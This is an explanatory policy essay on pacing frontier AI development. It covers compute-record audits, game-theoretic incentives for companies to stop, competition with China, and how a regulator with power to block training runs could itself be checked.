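Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how this could work for a single company:

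1. The company records every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model and data it used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs by purpose. The most important distinction is between work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
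4. An outside auditor checks them.

In their example, a company under no restrictions spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable. With pacing, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The same records could help verify a waiting period like Amodei's. They include the model behind each job, so an auditor could look for research jobs that used a model before the waiting period ended.

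The sorting is the hard part, because a project can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any such project as capabilities work. They also want the company to describe about 30 of its *other* projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute. Suppose that 1% of the compute in this group really goes to disguised capabilities research. The chance that a sample of 30 includes some of it is only

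1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

But after a year of reports every two weeks, the auditor would have 780 samples, and the chance would be above 99.9%. That assumes the auditor would recognise the project from its description, which is far from certain.

Dean and Larsen admit that this basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, but nobody has yet tried such a system against a determined cheat.

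Whether an error of 6% is small enough depends on the rule. If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities work might actually use 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. Under the rule that leaves only 5% for everything except customers and published safety research, the same error could raise that share to 11%, more than double the limit.

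A limit on compute also weakens with time. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds in a year, a company restricted to 20% could achieve about as much at the end of the year as it could have with 60% at the start. The records also don't show whether a particular model is dangerous. A regulator could use them to see whether a company is slowing down, but would still need tests and safety cases to decide which models the company may build.

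### If only one developer stops

The most common objection to stopping is that someone else will continue, as Amodei and his company have argued. A small table shows the problem. Suppose that companies A and B each decide whether to stop, and that the first number in each cell is how good the result is for A and the second how good it is for B:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
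| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B stops, company A gets 4 points by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. So A continues whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 point when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop doesn't help, because each company does better by breaking it. But if a government penalizes any company that continues by more than 1 point, both do better by stopping. California's maximum fine of $1 million is much too small to have that effect on a company with billions in revenue.

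The numbers assume that a company gains by racing ahead alone. If its managers believe that the next model could easily kill them too, continuing while B stops might be worth only 2:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to stop if B does. It continues only because it fears that B will. If *q* is the chance that B stops, stopping is better for A when

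3*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above one half. Here the companies need trust more than punishment, and reliable records of compute could provide it. How the companies see the danger therefore decides what kind of agreement can work. Executives who publicly call for everyone to slow down behave as if they were in the second table. The reluctance of most of them to slow down much by themselves fits either one.

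A national law would solve much of the problem between American companies, because it would bind all of them at once. That matters because the companies are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

### Would China comply?

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. How much this matters depends on how far ahead American companies are and how long the law would delay them. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that their lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

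Suppose that an American company finishes a new model every 90 days and that each one would make its research 20% faster than the last. With a 90-day wait, its researchers are always one model behind. For each model they lose

90 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 15 days,

or about 60 days a year, so a six-month lead would last three years even if China did not slow down at all. With the nine-month wait, they are three models behind, which reduces their speed by 42% and uses up the same lead in about 14 months. A complete stop would use it up in six months. The objection is therefore weak against a short wait and strong against an indefinite ban that only one country adopts.

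If American AI progress slowed, Chinese progress would probably slow too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues point out that these companies can train their models on the answers of more capable American ones, a technique called distillation, and can steal American algorithms. The United States could also slow Chinese progress directly by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Amodei supports three bills that would do this.

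China might agree to limits. Its leaders have no more reason than American ones to want an AI that nobody can control. Chinese scientists signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, and a leading Chinese developer signed the Seoul pledge. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the scientists' signatures do not bind their government, and a hotline is much easier to agree on than limits.

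Verification may be the greater obstacle. Dean and Larsen's auditors would read detailed records of a company's research, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors do that. Counting chips and measuring a data centre's power use would be easier, but would reveal less about what the chips were doing. The two countries could begin with a loose limit that rough inspections can verify, and tighten it only as inspections improve.

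### Who gains from the rules?

Sacks and others suspect that frontier companies want regulation because their smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Karpf (2026) raises a related worry from the other political side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a way to slow it down. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

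Amodei's principles would exempt companies far from the frontier, so they would not apply to a start-up that builds a small medical model. Strict limits on capability may hurt the leaders most, since followers could catch up while the leaders wait. The suspicion is more reasonable for companies that want to join the frontier. Before it earned anything, a new company might have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators and wait for months.

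Some rules would favour large companies by accident. If every frontier developer had to use 70% of its compute to serve customers, OpenAI could comply more easily than a new developer, which could not comply at all without customers. A regulator could fix that by applying the rule only to developers whose total compute exceeds a threshold. It could also charge companies for audits in proportion to their revenue.

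A large company's support for a safety rule is not a reason to dismiss it. Airlines may benefit from strict safety standards that keep out cheap competitors, but passengers still want the standards. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would restrict the company that proposes it. A law with a 60-to-90-day wait would restrict Anthropic more than its own 14-day wait does, although it would also restrict Anthropic's competitors.

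### Who controls the regulator?

An agency that could forbid companies to train AI models would have enormous power over the economy, science and war. Officials could use it to punish a company that criticises the president, or to reserve the best models for the army and intelligence services. This worry is more than theoretical, because the government's June order shut foreigners out of a company's two best models, and the government reversed it in less than three weeks.

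Lifland and colleagues concede that their preferred limit on risk would be especially vulnerable to "government malice and/or incompetence", because any estimate of existential risk is partly a matter of opinion. An official who dislikes a company could find an expert willing to give a high number. A limit on compute would be much harder to abuse in this way, though compute is a worse measure of the danger. Amodei instead wants agencies to follow a defined procedure before they block a model, to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

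Legislators could also make the agency publish its reasons, let companies appeal to a court, and apply the same thresholds to models that the government builds for itself. The last would be the hardest to achieve. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and other governments will want the same. An exemption that wide would let governments develop the most dangerous models with less public scrutiny than companies' models get now.

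If no agency could block a training run, a few executives would make these decisions, and the public can't vote them out. A legislature could reduce the risk of the agency abusing this power by letting it block a run for only 90 days at a time, with a court's approval for each extension. That would be enough time if the developer only needed to improve its security. But if nobody knew how to make the model safe, the court would have to keep extending the ban, perhaps for years, while the company and its investors argued that the danger was exaggerated.
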